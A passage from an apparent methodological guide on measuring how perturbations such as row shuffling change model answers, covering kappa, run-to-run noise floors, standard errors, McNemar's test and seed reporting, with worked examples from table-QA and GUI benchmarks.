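Where the cap restricts the flip rate, it can explain the whole correlation between flip rate and accuracy. This matters for VP because VP equals the flip rate when there are only two options. On these two-option benchmarks, flip rates divided by the cap had no clear relationship with accuracy.

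The correlation remained strong where there was no cap, and also when Ok and colleagues measured flips and accuracy on different questions (−0.94), different benchmarks (−0.89) or different orderings (−0.98). Coincidences within one set of answers therefore don't explain it. But these controls don't correct for chance as kappa does. Suppose a model chose independently each time it saw a four-option question, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. It would flip on 98% of the questions at 25% accuracy and on 68% at 75% accuracy, even though the cap is 100% in both cases. This arithmetic could account for part of the remaining correlation.

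Questions that a model got wrong in every ordering give better evidence that something besides accuracy affects flipping. Accuracy on these questions is always zero, yet the model was still more likely to flip when its two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question that flipped was paired with one that did not, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 76% of the time. Accurate models probably flip less partly because they have fewer near-ties, a real advantage that correcting for accuracy would partly remove.

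A low flip rate can also come from consistent errors. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines a model's probabilities for each ordering and its reverse. The method reduced flips substantially and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option every time rose by 6.2 points.

### What the correction hides

Users are affected by how many answers actually change, regardless of how many would change by chance. On the shuffled TAT-QA tables, OmniTab's correctness changed on 8.77% of the questions and TAPAS's on 10.04%. TAPAS users would still face those changes, even though the correctness of a system with its accuracy could have changed on far more questions.

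Kappa can even favour the system that is worse at keeping its correct answers. When accuracy is the same before and after, kappa equals 1 minus the sum of the loss rate among initially correct answers and the gain rate among initially wrong ones, and this is nearly true when accuracy changes only a little. The two rates count equally, even if a system has few wrong answers. For the systems above, they are:

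| System | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTab | 6.9% | 17.6% | 0.71 |
| TAPAS | 12.5% | 6.9% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.8% | 26.4% | 0.60 |
| LLaMA2 | 13.8% | 19.1% | 0.65 |

TAPAS has a higher kappa than OmniTab, although it lost nearly twice the share of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 kept more of its correct answers than LLaMA2 did but has a lower kappa, only because shuffling corrected more of its wrong answers, a change few users would object to.

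Raw VP is the right measure for estimating how many results will change in use, for example to plan how many cases to recheck. Kappa is better for testing whether a way of encoding tables makes a model less dependent on row order, when the models being compared differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are similar, the correction makes little difference. On TAT-QA, LLaMA2 and Binder began within a quarter of a point of each other, and LLaMA2 was slightly ahead on both VP and kappa.

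## How many answers would change with no perturbation at all?

A language model can answer the same question about the same table correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Some of the changes that variation percentage (VP) counts after a perturbation would therefore have happened without it. The noise floor is the VP between two runs on the same unperturbed input.

### Why the same input can get different answers

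A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and most systems then draw one at random, weighted by probability, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the likeliest token, so in theory the same input always produces the same answer.

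In practice, a model may not give the same answer to the same input, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's probabilities come from very long sums. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The results then differ slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

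How many answers change depends heavily on the number format. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size for three open models that always chose the most likely token. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the first token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and 25% of the outputs had diverged by the 20th token. With float16, which rounds about eight times more finely, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

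### How often do final answers change at temperature zero?

Many differences in wording leave the final answer the same. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured both by giving a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 4B Instruct, 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The temperature was zero throughout. Rane ran the test three times with the questions in the same order, restarting the server program each time, and twice more with the questions in a different order:

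| Share of questions on which two runs differ | After a restart | With questions reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 24.56% | 29.00% |
| Extracted answer | 3.01% | 3.57% |
| Correctness (VP) | 1.38% | 1.72% |

A small difference in a model's output can grow into a different answer. On one math word problem, the model correctly answered 26 after every restart. When Rane switched on a feature that reuses earlier calculations, the new output matched the old one for the first 46% of its characters, then added one word to a sentence and reached the wrong answer, 13.

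Such differences are more likely to arise in long answers. When the questions were reordered, VP was about 6% on MATH500, where solutions could be up to 4,096 tokens long, but at most 0.41% on MMLU. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise finds that numerical differences matter less for models that give shorter answers, and for models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Systems that only choose between listed options can be steadier. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two such models on 2,400 decisions. Restarting the server, or changing the serving software, the batch size or a low-level calculation routine, changed between 0 and 0.92% of the choices. The highest figure came from restarting a 4-bit version of the larger model. A server program that handled one request at a time reproduced every result exactly. Khan and Tiwari also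 found no changes in 2,294 decisions when they varied the batch size and input order. Their model uses 32-bit numbers and chooses an option in a single step.

Models behind commercial services can be much less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. These rates are rough because the test had 29 questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a model grader at temperature zero with identical settings and found agreement of 96.7% and 93.3% on its main verdicts, so 3.3% and 6.7% of them changed.

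*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero. Researchers using those models must measure the noise from sampling. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples for 92.8% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ. Two of GPT-5's samples therefore differed, on average, on between 2.9% and 7.2% of the questions. Small models gave the same answer in all five samples for only 35% to 45% of the questions, so two of their samples differed, on average, on at least 22%. These LSAT figures are answer-change rates, so the corresponding VPs may be lower.

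### The formula for the noise floor

Suppose a system answers a question correctly with probability p, and two runs are independent. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p × (1 − p). The chance of the reverse is (1 − p) × p. Adding them gives the chance that correctness changes:

Chance of a change = 2p(1 − p)

If the system gets a question right with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two independent runs gets it right is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 for a question the system always gets right or always gets wrong, 18% when p is 90%, and 50% when p is 50%. The expected noise floor is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all questions.

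Take a test of 100 questions:

| Number of questions | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers per run | Expected changes between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **80** | **10** |

Accuracy averages 80% and VP is 10%, although the input has not changed. On average, five of the ten changes are losses and five are gains, so the expected Emd is zero. If a researcher shuffled the tables before the second run and row order had no effect on the system, VP would still be about 10%.

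Accuracy alone doesn't determine the floor. A system that always gets the same 80 questions right also has an accuracy of 80%, but its floor is zero. A system with an 80% chance of getting each question right has a floor of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. This is the highest possible floor at that accuracy, and it equals the expected VP that kappa uses when accuracy is the same before and after. In the example, the floor of 10% gives a kappa of 1 − 10/32 = 0.69 without any perturbation. Even a system that ignores row order can be sure of a kappa of 1 only if its answers don't vary from run to run.

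*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise", and distinguishes it from "data noise", which comes from testing a limited set of questions. The variance due to prediction noise on one question is p(1 − p), so the noise floor is twice the average of that variance across questions.

### How Zhang and colleagues correct for noise

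In their tests with meaningless text, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, so chance alone produced differences between conditions. They estimated the size of these differences with a bootstrap, using only the 20 answers that each model gave to each question without added text:

1. For each question, draw a group of answers at random from those 20 and treat it as a pseudo-baseline.
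2. Draw ten more groups from the same 20 answers and treat them as if the model had given them with the ten contexts.
3. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from these groups, using the same definitions as in the real experiment.
4. Do this 1,000 times and average each score. The two averages are the noise floors.
5. Subtract each floor from the score in the real experiment.

Because all the groups come from the same unperturbed answers, any difference between them is due to chance. For example, if a model answered a question correctly 10 times out of 20, its success rate might be 55% in the pseudo-baseline and 45% in the pseudo-contexts, an apparent drop of 10 points even though no text was added.

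The correction can be large. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the floor accounted for 2.2 of the 6.5 points of observed instability and 11.0 of the 30.7 points of observed worst-tail degradation. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, it accounted for 5.3 of the 6.6 points of observed instability, so about four fifths of the apparent effect was noise.

Collecting more answers per question lowers the floor for instability, because averages vary less than single answers. For a question with a success rate of 50%, two averages of 20 answers differ by about 12.5 points by chance. VP compares single answers, which differ in correctness half the time for such a question, so repeating the comparison makes the estimate of VP more precise but does not lower its floor.

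Zhang and colleagues caution that their method subtracts the average noise expected when the context has no effect, and that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the context's effect. One reason is that noise adds less to large changes than to small ones. If the context lowers a success rate by 40 points, chance will sometimes make the measured drop larger and sometimes smaller, so it adds almost nothing on average. Subtracting the full average noise expected with no effect then removes part of the real effect.

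Their split-sample check on worst-tail degradation uses half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, without any subtraction. A question that looked bad in the first half only by chance would not be expected to look bad again in the second. They used each half in both roles and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the split-sample method gave a drop of 23.5 points (95% interval 14.3 to 33.7), compared with 30.7 before the subtraction and 19.7 after it. The split-sample drop was larger than the corrected one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that the subtraction usually removes too much. The split-sample method may itself underestimate the drop for the worst tenth, because half of the answers identify the worst-affected questions less reliably than all of them would.

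### Why subtracting the floor does not identify the affected answers

If VP is 16% after a perturbation and the noise floor is 10%, the difference of 6 percentage points doesn't show which answers the perturbation changed. A question that the system gets wrong because of the new row order looks the same as one that it gets wrong by chance.

Even the figure of 6% may be misleading. For a question with a success rate of p₀ before the perturbation and p₁ after it, the expected difference between VP and the noise floor is:

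p₀(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₀) = (1 − 2p₀)(p₁ − p₀)

If the success rate without perturbation, p₀, is 50%, VP minus the noise floor is zero no matter what the perturbation does. If the perturbation raises the success rate from 90% to 100%, the difference is −8 points, because the answer has become steadier. VP can therefore be below the noise floor even when the perturbation has a real effect.

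Running the perturbed input twice as well solves this problem. The second pair of runs has its own noise floor, with an expected value of 2p₁(1 − p₁) for each question. Subtracting the average of the two floors from VP gives:

p₀(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁) = (p₁ − p₀)²

The expected excess is then the average squared change in success rate, which is zero only if no success rate has changed. The table shows the expected results for three perturbations of the 100-question test:

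| Effect of the perturbation | Emd | VP | Floor, original | Floor, perturbed | VP minus average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 6 questions go from always right to always wrong | −6 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 6 |
| Of the 20 uncertain questions, 10 become always right and 10 always wrong | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5 |

In the last case, the perturbation affects 20 questions, but Emd and VP are the same as if it had affected none. Only the second run on the perturbed input reveals the change. In a real test, chance can make the excess slightly negative or positive even when the perturbation has no effect.

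To find out which questions a perturbation affects, a researcher needs either many answers to each question or a system without noise. Rane removed the noise with "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share a batch. All the restarts and reorderings then produced identical texts, but the model ran about 4% more slowly. Without noise, any change after a perturbation must come from the altered input. But the answer may have changed only because two tokens were almost equally likely, in which case many other small edits could have had the same effect.

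### Does noise explain GPT-3.5's results on shuffled rows?

The FREB-TQA results look different with a noise floor in mind. For WikiTableQuestions, Zhou and colleagues report these VPs for four changes to the rows:

| Change | TAPEX | OmniTab | TAPAS | Binder | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all rows | 7.43% | 4.46% | 7.54% | 9.03% | 11.31% |
| Move the answer's row to the top part | 3.31% | 2.51% | 4.46% | 11.43% | 12.80% |
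| Move it to the middle part | 1.71% | 3.43% | 3.54% | 10.86% | 11.09% |
| Move it to the bottom part | 4.23% | 3.09% | 4.57% | 10.06% | 10.51% |

The trained table models TAPEX, OmniTab and TAPAS all had a lower VP when one row moved than when all the rows did. GPT-3.5's VP stayed between 10.5% and 12.8%, and the VP of Binder, which uses GPT-3.5 to write its queries, also varied little. A common noise floor of around 10% would produce this pattern. It would also explain why GPT-3.5's losses and gains nearly cancelled, with an Emd between −0.46 and −1.49 points.

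However, GPT-3.5 may be about equally sensitive to any change in row order. Zhou and colleagues say they gave it three worked examples in the prompt, but they report neither a temperature nor a repeat run on the original tables. The VP of 0 they list for every system without perturbation is not evidence that the answers were stable, because comparing a run with itself would always give 0. If the temperature was zero, recent measurements suggest that noise alone would probably have produced a VP of only a few per cent, and most of the reported VP would be due to the row changes. If it was 1.0, noise could account for nearly all of it.

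Noise cannot explain all of the changed predictions. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 had a VP of 16.1% to 18.5% under column changes, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 to 7.3 points. On WikiSQL, its VP ranged from 10.4% to 13.6% across the four row changes. With thousands of questions, that spread is too wide to be chance variation around a constant noise level.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that shuffling rows and columns affects language models more than it affects the trained table models. The drops in accuracy support this for columns. For rows, the comparison depends mostly on VP, and randomness in the language models' answers may have inflated their VP.

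### Measuring the floor in a new test

One extra run on the original input gives a first estimate of the noise floor. The researcher should report the variation percentage (VP) between the two original runs beside the VP after perturbation. All runs need the same temperature, model version and server settings, and the grader should grade each run separately so that the floor includes grading noise.

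The repeat run should also vary anything else that may differ in the perturbed run. Rane tested seven server features that should not alter a model's answers, and three of them appeared to change more results than a restart did. But sending the same questions in a different order had a similar effect, and none of the seven features clearly changed more results than reordering did. The server may also batch perturbed inputs differently, so the repeat run should send the questions in a new order.

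Three or more original runs are better than two. Two of Rane's restarts differed in correctness on 25 questions and another two on 62, while his averages imply 53 for the remaining pair. When he used the pair with 25 changes as the floor, his test wrongly rejected an unchanged system. With K runs, of which k are correct on a given question, the estimated chance of a change is:

2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

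If only one of three runs answers a question correctly, two of the three possible pairs of runs differ in correctness, so the fraction for that question is 2/3. The average of this fraction over all questions is the noise floor.

If the budget allows, the researcher should also repeat the run on the perturbed tables. For the perturbation that makes six questions always wrong, the researcher would then report "Emd −6 points; VP 16%, compared with 10% between runs on the original tables and 10% between runs on the perturbed tables."

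## How large must an accuracy change be before it counts as real?

In the test by Zhou and colleagues, shuffling the rows lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by 0.57 points. With 175 questions, that is a net loss of one correct answer per shuffle, and another 175 questions of the same kind could easily have produced a net gain. This uncertainty, which comes from testing these questions and not others like them, is called item-sampling error. It matters whenever the test questions represent a larger set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions as an exception, because only the listed questions count.

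### The standard error of Emd

Score each question −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 for no change. The average score is Emd. Squaring the scores turns every change into 1 and leaves the rest at 0, so the average squared score is VP. The variance of any set of numbers is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is VP − Emd². Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured Emd and its value over an unlimited supply of such questions:

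Standard error of Emd = √((VP − Emd²) / N)

Emd and VP must be fractions here, not percentages. Emd² is usually tiny, so for a given number of questions, VP determines how precisely we can estimate Emd. Suppose two perturbations each lower accuracy by 1 point on 1,000 questions. With a VP of 2%, the standard error is 0.45 points and the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −1.9 to −0.1 points. With a VP of 20%, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8 points. The 1-point drop is therefore fairly well established in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second.

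For GPT-3.5 with shuffled rows, VP was 11.31%, so the standard error for one shuffle is √(0.1131 / 175), or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval around the Emd of −0.57 runs from −5.6 to +4.4. Zhou and colleagues report the Emd with ±1.20, which is the spread between shuffles of the same questions and doesn't include item-sampling error.

A result near zero is more informative on a larger test. The WikiSQL part of the benchmark has roughly 5,500 questions within the length limit. GPT-3.5's Emd there was −0.27 points with a VP of 10.37%, which gives a standard error of 0.43 points and an interval from −1.1 to +0.6. Neither test detects a fall in accuracy, but only the larger one makes a fall of several points unlikely.

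### Why the two runs are not separate samples

Some researchers calculate the error as if the two runs had used different questions, by adding the variances of the two accuracies:

√((A0 × (1 − A0) + A1 × (1 − A1)) / N)

For GPT-3.5, this gives 4.5 points instead of 2.5. The larger figure would be correct if the shuffled tables had 175 new questions, because one set might have been harder than the other. When both runs use the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

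How much the formula for separate samples misstates the error depends on kappa, because the formula assumes that correctness before and after the perturbation is independent. When accuracy barely changes, the paired error is √(1 − kappa) times the unpaired error. GPT-3.5's kappa is about 0.68, so its paired error is 57% of the unpaired one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case for compressed models, in which accuracy is about 50% and VP is about 10%. Ignoring the pairing in that case overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2, which makes real falls in accuracy harder to distinguish from noise.

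Many papers report the two accuracies but not VP. The standard error of one model's accuracy can then serve as an estimate of the paired error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares over 100,000 pairs of models and finds that the two are usually close. For GPT-3.5, this estimate would be 3.1 points. It will tend to be too high for perturbations, because the finding comes from pairs of different models, and one model's predictions on two versions of a table should agree more often.

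### How many questions does a test need?

A researcher can turn the formula around to find how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true change at the usual 5% significance level:

N = 7.85 × (VP − Emd²) / Emd²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A change counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to pass that threshold 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version for comparing two models. Approximate results for perturbation tests are:

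| True change in accuracy | VP 2% | VP 10% | VP 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,600 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 390 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | Impossible | 310 | 620 |

With 175 questions and a VP of 11.31%, GPT-3.5's accuracy would have had to fall by about 7 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A researcher who decides in advance to look only for falls can use a one-sided test, which lowers the number of questions needed to detect a 1-point fall to about 6,200 at a VP of 10% and 1,200 at a VP of 2%.

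Removing questions whose results are unlikely to change is cheaper than writing more questions. Kübler and colleagues recommend it because those questions cost money to run and don't help show whether losses exceed gains. They cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half and kept most of the questions whose results changed. Emd is larger on a reduced set like this than on the full benchmark, so the two values are not comparable.

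Asking each question several times also helps, because part of VP is noise between runs. If a researcher averages K answers to each version of a question, and F is the average of the noise floors on the original and perturbed inputs, the standard error becomes:

√((VP − Emd² − F × (1 − 1/K)) / N)

VP still refers to single answers here. In the earlier example of 100 questions where a perturbation made six questions always wrong, VP was 16% and both floors were 10%. The standard error is 4.0 points with one answer per version and 2.6 with ten. With unlimited answers it would still be 2.4 points, all of it item-sampling error. Averaging can help more when most of the error comes from noise in the answers. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that averaging lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points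 to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which sampling more answers per question cannot reduce. For example, if a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, then at a temperature of zero it answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, and the variance between questions triples.

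### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the statistician of that name published in 1947, needs only the numbers of losses and gains. If a perturbation has no overall effect on accuracy, a question whose correctness changes is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test asks whether the split is too uneven for fair tosses:

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

McNemar's statistic is z². If the true Emd is zero, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Apart from its sign, z is Emd divided by √(VP / N). This divisor is the standard error without the Emd² term, which is left out because the test assumes that the true change is zero.

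With 10 losses and 6 gains, z is 4 / 4 = 1, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 32% of the time. GPT-3.5's 52 losses and 47 gains over five shuffles give a z of only 0.5, even before correcting for the repeated questions.

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for small counts. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. For 16 tosses, it gives a 45% chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6, compared with 32% from the formula. A common correction to the formula, subtracting 1 from the difference before dividing, also gives 45%. In the exact version, five losses and no gains have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, so fewer than six changes can never be significant at the 5% level.

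Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test to check whether compression has lowered a model's accuracy. A compressed Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.79 points across several benchmarks, but the p-value was 0.00002. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for calling accuracy changes of up to 2 points negligible without considering sampling error. Dutta and colleagues' own figures support this criticism. If they used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the 0.78-point fall for Llama 2 70B is 3.9 standard errors and almost certainly real. The 0.14-point fall for the 13-billion-parameter chat model is only 0.7 standard errors, although its variation percentage was higher.

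McNemar's test, like Emd, does not detect changes that cancel out. VP counts these changes, and its standard error is √(VP × (1 − VP) / N), which is 2.4 points for GPT-3.5 with shuffled rows.

### When questions share a table

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Table benchmarks often include several questions about one table, and if moving a single row causes errors on five of them, those errors are closer to one observation than to five. Zhou and colleagues list 2,831 questions on 346 tables in the WikiTableQuestions development set (about eight per table) and 2,265 on 148 tables in SQA (about fifteen). Their 175 questions may therefore include several on one table, in which case the true error for GPT-3.5 is probably more than 2.5 points.

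Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. For Emd, the calculation is:

1. Subtract Emd from each question's score of −1, 0 or +1.
2. Add up the results for each table, so that changes in the same direction accumulate and opposite changes cancel.
3. Square each table's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by N.

In a test of 100 questions, five on each of 20 tables, 10 losses and 6 gains give a standard error of 4.0 points under the simple formula. If two tables account for all the losses, a third for five gains and a fourth for the last gain, the clustered standard error is 8.7 points. Miller measured accuracy rather than Emd, and found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same problems in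 ten languages.

Qiao and colleagues accounted for clustering when they measured how shuffling visual tokens changed accuracy. Their 192 questions concerned 32 images, so they resampled whole images, with all their questions, 10,000 times. The average change was −0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −3.47 to +3.30. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of three points, so the small average does not show that token order is unimportant to accuracy.

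### Style and zoom changes in GUI-Perturbed

A recent study of computer-use models shows how the choice of test affects the conclusion. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, gave models a screenshot of a web page and an instruction, and the models had to output the point to click. An answer was correct if the point lay inside the right element. The benchmark has 390 such steps from Mind2Web, an archive of real websites. Each step appears on the original page and with three perturbations:

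- **Style:** random visual styles and reordered buttons.
- **Precision:** the page at 70% zoom.
- **Text shrink:** smaller fonts.

The target element stays the same, although its position on the screen may change. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that every step had an unambiguous instruction and a correctly marked target in all four versions. Each step has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1), with and without written reasoning.

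Three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes make 12 configurations, or 4,680 before-and-after pairs for each perturbation. The paper's "flip rate" is VP. The Emd and z columns follow from its counts:

| Perturbation | Losses | Gains | VP | Emd | z from pooled counts | Significant configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | −5.2 points | 9.1 | 9 of 12 |
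| Style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | −1.2 points | 2.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Text shrink | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | −0.7 points | 1.5 | 0 of 12 |

Style changes altered the correctness of 698 answers, and precision changes altered 726. Precision changes made two answers wrong for every one they corrected, while style changes made only 1.2 wrong. The pooled counts for style changes give a z of 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the net effect of style changes was not distinguishable from zero.

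This is because Wang and colleagues tested each configuration separately instead of pooling the counts. They used McNemar's test with the correction described above, or the exact version if there were fewer than 25 changes. Each test had only 390 pairs. At a VP of 14.9%, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.5 points, so most of the tests would miss a fall of 1.2 points.

Taken separately, the 12 tests do not detect an effect of style changes on accuracy, but they do not rule one out. One of the 12 was significant. On average, about 0.5 would be significant by chance if style changes had no effect, and about one would be if they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in every configuration.

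The pooled z of 2.2 is not reliable either, because the same 390 steps recur in all 12 configurations. Wang and colleagues report no adjustment for this, so it doesn't explain their conclusion, but it weakens the case against that conclusion. If r is the average correlation between two configurations' change scores on the same step, the variance of the pooled Emd is 1 + 11r times what it would be if the configurations were independent. A correlation of just 0.023 would bring z below 1.96. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between different models' changes when they added meaningless text, but these configurations include the same model with and without reasoning, and all three models share a base, so a correlation above 0.023 is quite plausible.

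The result for precision changes is much firmer. Even if all 12 configurations changed identically on every step, leaving only 390 independent observations, z would still be 2.6. The steps may not be fully independent, though, because several can come from one website.

Some of the changes may also be noise between runs. For the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 with precision changes, the paper reports 169 losses and 79 gains in one place and 162 losses and 76 gains in another, which suggests that repeat runs differed slightly. Wang and colleagues do not report a noise floor.

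The wording of the instruction had much larger effects. On the original pages, accuracy was 27 to 56 points lower with relational instructions than with direct ones. The tests of these differences assumed that the two sets of answers came from separate samples, which ignores the pairing, but gaps this large would also be significant in a paired test.

### Comparing two systems

A significant fall in one system's accuracy and a nonsignificant fall in another's don't establish that the first system is less robust, because the difference between their Emds has its own standard error. On the 175 WikiTableQuestions items, shuffling columns gave GPT-3.5 an Emd of −7.31 points and a VP of 18.51%, while OmniTab had an Emd of −0.91 points and a VP of 5.94%. If each published average is treated as the result of one shuffle, the standard errors of the Emds are 3.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.8 for OmniTab,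 so only GPT-3.5's fall is significant.

The two Emds differ by 6.4 points. If the two systems' changes are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points, and the 95% interval for GPT-3.5's Emd minus OmniTab's runs from −13.6 to +0.8. The difference is therefore not significant, even though one system's fall is significant and the other's is not.

A positive correlation would narrow the interval. Miller's formula for paired comparisons, applied to change scores, is:

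√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two Emds, and r is the correlation between the two systems' scores of −1, 0 or +1 on the same questions. With r above about 0.25, the difference between GPT-3.5 and OmniTab would be significant. Calculating r requires the results for each question, not just the published averages. With those results, a reader can also calculate the standard error of the difference directly by subtracting one system's score from the other's on every question and dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √N, or by using the clustered calculation if questions share tables.

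## How should results be reported when the perturbation is random?

A ten-row table has 3,628,800 possible row orders, and a researcher can test only a few of them. A perturbation seed is the number that fixes one random draw, such as one row order for each table in a test. A different seed produces different orders and usually a slightly different exact match difference (Emd) and variation percentage (VP). Readers therefore need to know how many seeds a study used, how the researchers combined the results, and what the number after a ± sign means.

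### What varies from run to run

Two runs of the same test can differ because they use different perturbation seeds, because decoding samples different words, or because the researchers retrained the model from a new random starting point.

Zhou and colleagues ran the random perturbations with five seeds and reported the standard deviation across them. Transposing has no such standard deviation because there is only one way to transpose a table, but the result still isn't exact. On transposed WikiTableQuestions tables, GPT-3.5 had an Emd of −18.86 points and a VP of 25.71%. With 175 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.5 points for one row shuffle.

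When Yang and colleagues tested TableFormer, they instead fixed the perturbation seed for reproducibility and reported the median of five runs. Since the shuffled tables were the same each time, the runs presumably differed in training. The medians therefore estimate the result of training the model again, but they don't show how much the results depend on those particular row orders.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions at a temperature of zero, using one fixed seed for both the perturbation and the models' answers. Others can repeat this test, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different seed.

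Decoding noise can also cause much of the spread between results. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), where models suggested uses for plastic bottles, differences between a model's answers to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance. A comparison based on one answer per prompt may therefore show only noise. In FREB-TQA, GPT-3.5 produced new answers for every shuffle, so its spread over five seeds may include decoding noise as well as the effect of row order.

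To separate variation due to decoding from variation due to row order, a researcher can run each shuffled file at least twice. Differences between runs on the same file come from decoding, and any additional differences between files come from the row orders. If only the average matters, using a new shuffle for every run is better because each run then helps average out both kinds of noise.

### Means and medians

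Means keep the link between the two metrics and the losses and gains, while medians may break it. Here are three invented runs on 100 questions:

| | Losses | Gains | Emd | VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 8 | +6 | 10% |
| Run 2 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 8% |
| Run 3 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 15% |
| **Mean** | 6 | 5 | −1 | 11% |
| **Median** | 6 | 5 | −4 | 10% |

The mean Emd and VP give (11 + 1) / 2 = 6 losses and (11 − 1) / 2 = 5 gains, which are the correct means. The medians give 7 losses and 3 gains, although the median numbers of losses and gains are 6 and 5. The median Emd comes from the second run and the median VP from the first, so they don't describe the same set of answers.

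This affects the TableFormer results. For the larger version of TAPAS, applying the formulas to the 6.3-point fall and the VP of 15.1% gives losses of 10.7% and gains of 4.4%, but these two figures are only approximate. Even the fall is a difference between two medians, which may not equal the median fall. One failed training run hardly affects a median, and a researcher who prefers medians for this reason can preserve the link between the measures by publishing the losses and gains for each run.

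### What the ± sign means

Zhou and colleagues report an Emd of −0.57 ± 1.20 points for GPT-3.5 on WikiTableQuestions with shuffled rows, where 1.20 is the standard deviation across seeds. Researchers normally calculate this by summing the squared differences from the mean, dividing by the number of seeds minus one, and taking the square root.

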